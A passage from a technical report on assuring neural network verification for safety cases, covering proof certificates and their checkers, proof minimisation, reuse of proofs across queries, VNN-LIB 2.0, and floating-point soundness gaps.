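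The scoring is also too lenient for a safety case. Since a wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one gains, a tool would gain points on average by guessing whenever it was more than 93.75% sure. A good score is evidence that a verifier is usually right, but an assessor needs evidence about the particular proof in the safety case.

### How a proof certificate works

A proof certificate is a record of the verifier's reasoning that a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs optimised for speed, so proving that one contains no errors is usually impractical. If every proof comes with a certificate, the assessor has to trust only the much simpler checker.

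*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a copy of the search tree with a list of multipliers at each leaf. The multipliers show how to combine the network's equations into one that no allowed input can satisfy. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints at a leaf contradict each other.

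The small network has such a certificate. With both inputs between 0 and 1, the first neuron is always active. In the case where the second neuron is active too, the network gives three equations:

- y − h1 + h2 − 0.5 = 0
- h1 − x1 − x2 = 0
- h2 − x1 + x2 = 0

The certificate for this leaf consists of the multipliers 1, 1 and −1. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives y − 2·x2 − 0.5 = 0. A violation would need y < 0, and x2 is never negative, so the left side would be below −0.5 and could not equal zero. This leaf therefore contains no violation.

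To check a whole certificate, the program works through the tree from the root:

1. It confirms that the root contains the right network and specification.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of one neuron, and adds the constraints for each phase.
3. It checks any lemmas, which are intermediate bounds that the verifier derived from the ReLUs. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Each lemma must follow one of a fixed list of rules.
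4. At each leaf, it combines the equations with the stored multipliers and confirms the contradiction.

The checker doesn't have to choose splits or search for multipliers. It also never has to divide, which reduces numerical problems.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues checked Marabou's proofs of 113 ACAS Xu queries. Recording the certificates added 5.7% to the running time on average. The checker accepted every leaf of the search tree for 97 queries. Across all 113 trees, which had over 1.46 million leaves, it rejected the multipliers at 77 leaves. A slower solver, cvc5, then proved each of those 77 leaves in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right even though parts of its proofs were wrong.

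The certificates don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search starts. Isac and colleagues also switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs, so the 5.7% probably doesn't include the slowdown from switching them off.

### How large certificates are and how long they take to check

Certificates can become very large because the verifier stores thousands of lemmas that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes them by working backwards from each leaf. It finds the bounds that the contradiction relies on, then the lemmas behind those bounds, and so on. It can often drop further lemmas because the contradiction holds by a margin. In the example, the left side was below −0.5 and only had to be below zero.

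The table gives averages for four of their six benchmarks. Proof size is the number of lists of multipliers, for leaves and lemmas together.

| Benchmark | Proof size before | Proof size after | Verification time before | Verification time after | Checking time before | Checking time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 52,890 | 266 s | 295 s | 66 s | 8 s |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,284 | 87 s | 93 s | 14 s | 3 s |
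| Digits (CORA) | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,278 s | 1,583 s | 1,633 s | 266 s |
| Text classifiers | 55,067 | 10,119 | 14.7 s | 14.9 s | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

On the digit queries, checking the original certificates took longer than finding the proofs. Without minimisation, Marabou also ran out of its 16 GB of memory on 57 of 180 ACAS Xu queries. When it removed only the unused lemmas, it never ran out of memory, although 29 queries reached the five-hour time limit.

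Marabou's original checker is part of the tool and uses the tool's own proof format. PICID instead writes certificates in Alethe, a standard format for logic solvers, so the independent program Carcara can check them using arithmetic of unlimited precision. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified proof checker for neural networks, and it is limited to small networks because it lacks support for basic optimisations that verifiers use.

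Certificates are still harder to obtain than verdicts. The PICID tests include 180 ACAS Xu queries, 135 of which concern true properties. PICID proved 110 of these properties on 16 cores, and Carcara confirmed 98 of the certificates. One certificate had a gap PICID had marked, and Carcara ran out of time or memory on the other 11. NeuralSAT proved all 135 properties but generated certificates for only 80, and its checker confirmed 58 of those before reaching its limits.

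NeuralSAT's certificates use the format that *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* proposes for any branch-and-bound verifier. They record the tree of neuron phases but leave more of the calculation to the checker. The paper proves its checking algorithm correct, but the checker calls an integer programming solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so an assessor also has to trust that solver.

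### Certificates for reused work

No published checker appears to handle templates shared between queries or conflicts inherited from an earlier query. The closest proposals cover reuse only within a single query. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a verifier that exports each learned lemma with a certificate in exact fractions, so that other parts of the same search can use it safely. The paper makes no claims about performance. PICID's developers plan to let parallel workers on one query share conflicts together with their proofs.

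Extending this to later queries should be fairly simple for conflicts, because the old multipliers still work when the input region shrinks. If x2 must now be at least 0.2, the left side of the combined equation is below −0.9 instead of −0.5, so the contradiction becomes stronger. If x2 may go down to −0.5, the left side could be positive and the checker would reject the conflict, so an assessor would not have to trust the calling program's claim that one query is narrower than another. But the verifier would have to use the same preprocessing for both queries, or the multipliers might refer to different equations.

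The old multipliers can still prove a leaf after the weights change. If the weight on h2 changes from −1 to −1.2, the same multipliers give y + 0.2·h2 − 2·x2 − 0.5 = 0. Since h2 is at most 1, the left side is below −0.3 for any violation, so the leaf is still proved. With a weight of −1.6, the left side could be as high as 0.1, so the checker would reject the leaf, and the property does fail at that weight. Nobody seems to have measured how often old multipliers still work after an update to a real network.

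A template needs a certificate in two parts. The first part must show that every point in the template leads to an acceptable output. This is an ordinary query on the later layers, so an existing tool could certify it. The second part must show that the query's values at the template layer lie inside the template. This is harder to certify, because verifiers usually obtain these values with zonotopes or linear bounds. PICID doesn't use such methods. Its developers describe them as intrinsically complex to prove, but plan to support them in future.

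*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), a work in progress, proposes a similar two-part certificate. One part proves the property for a smaller, simplified network, and the other proves that the simplified network covers everything the original network can do. If the simplified network also covered an updated version of the original, the first part could be reused unchanged.

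A restarted search tree needs no special certificate. A proof-producing verifier that starts from the old leaves can write a new certificate for the new network, and the checker can check it without a record of where the splits came from.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 standardises

VNN-LIB is the common language for writing specifications for neural network verifiers. Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on *vnn-list*, the research community's mailing list, on 14 December 2025. Version 2.0 gives the language a formal grammar, a system of number types and a precise mathematical meaning, which its developers have formalised in the proof assistant Agda. The network remains in a separate file, usually in the ONNX format, and VNN-LIB 2.0 is designed to work with any ONNX version.

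This helps with reuse because two tools should now interpret the same specification in the same way, and a program could compare two specifications to decide whether one is narrower. But VNN-LIB 2.0 is a language for queries and has no common format for templates, conflicts, search trees or certificates, so tools can't use it to exchange proof work. Alethe can carry certificates between tools, but so far only as complete proofs of single queries. The network is in its own file, so an assessor also has to confirm that the specification and the certificate refer to the same network.

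### Rounding, order of operations and hardware

Even with a perfect certificate, the deployed program may not behave exactly like the network in the proof. Floating-point rounding means that the order of operations can change the answer. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. If the two large numbers cancel first, the answer is 1. Processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and the order can vary between runs.

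*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the output that the network would have in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness, even for verifiers that account for their own rounding errors.

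The study tested this with image classifiers built to work normally in some computing environments and misclassify almost everything in others. One had 98.11% accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 64-bit arithmetic, and its counterpart had the reverse. Another changed its behaviour on the same processor depending on whether it received one image at a time or ten. All eight verifiers missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the four kinds of test.

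Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, which matters mainly when a property holds by a tiny margin. The attack is more concerning when a developer gets a network from an outside supplier, because a valid proof about the network's weights would not reveal the hidden behaviour.

A proof carried from a full-precision network to a quantised one has to cover both the rounded weights and any rounding the onboard processor does between layers. Checking a margin or re-proving a template on the rounded weights shows only that the property holds for those weights in exact arithmetic. One way to cover the processor's rounding is to prove a limit on the total error it causes. For example, if each of two scores can be wrong by at most 0.01, the gap between them needs a proved margin of more than 0.02.

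Quantisation could also make the final proof more reliable, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no value exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions as scaled integers, as a possible route to practically sound verification because its rounding error has a known limit. They also show that interval bounds are practically sound for floating-point programs if the program's order of operations, precision and rounding rules never vary and the verifier follows them exactly. An assessor relying on this result would need a record of the processor, the library versions and the number of inputs the program handles at once, since a change to any of these could invalidate the proof.

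### Whether to require a fresh run before approval

A developer could reuse proofs during development, then run every query from scratch on the final network. The assessor would then not have to examine the stored results or the code that reuses them. This takes little compute for small networks. Rerunning all the ACAS Xu queries, for example, would probably take less time than auditing old templates and conflicts. Using a different verifier for the final run would also guard against errors in the first verifier.

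If a certificate is available, checking it independently is much better evidence than repeating the run with the same verifier, because a soundness bug in the verifier would probably produce the same wrong answer again. A fresh run also adds little after a restarted search, which has already computed every bound on the final network.

For larger projects, a fresh run may be too slow or may not finish. IVAN, for example, solved some queries on which a fresh run timed out. If an assessor required a fresh run, any proofs among these would be recorded as "unknown", although nothing is wrong with them. A team that updates its network every month would also lose much of the benefit of reuse if it had to repeat every query before each release.

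A second verifier could prove each template again on the final network, which takes one query on the later layers. On the digit classifier, this means one extra proof per image instead of 729, and it removes the error that would affect the most queries. The assessor would still depend on the first verifier for the early layers and for the comparisons with the template.

The developer could also rerun a random sample of the reused results. If 300 reruns all confirm the original answers, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers would fail the same check. This helps find faults in the reuse code, but it provides statistical evidence instead of proof, and an error rate just below 1% could still mean seven wrong answers among 729 queries.
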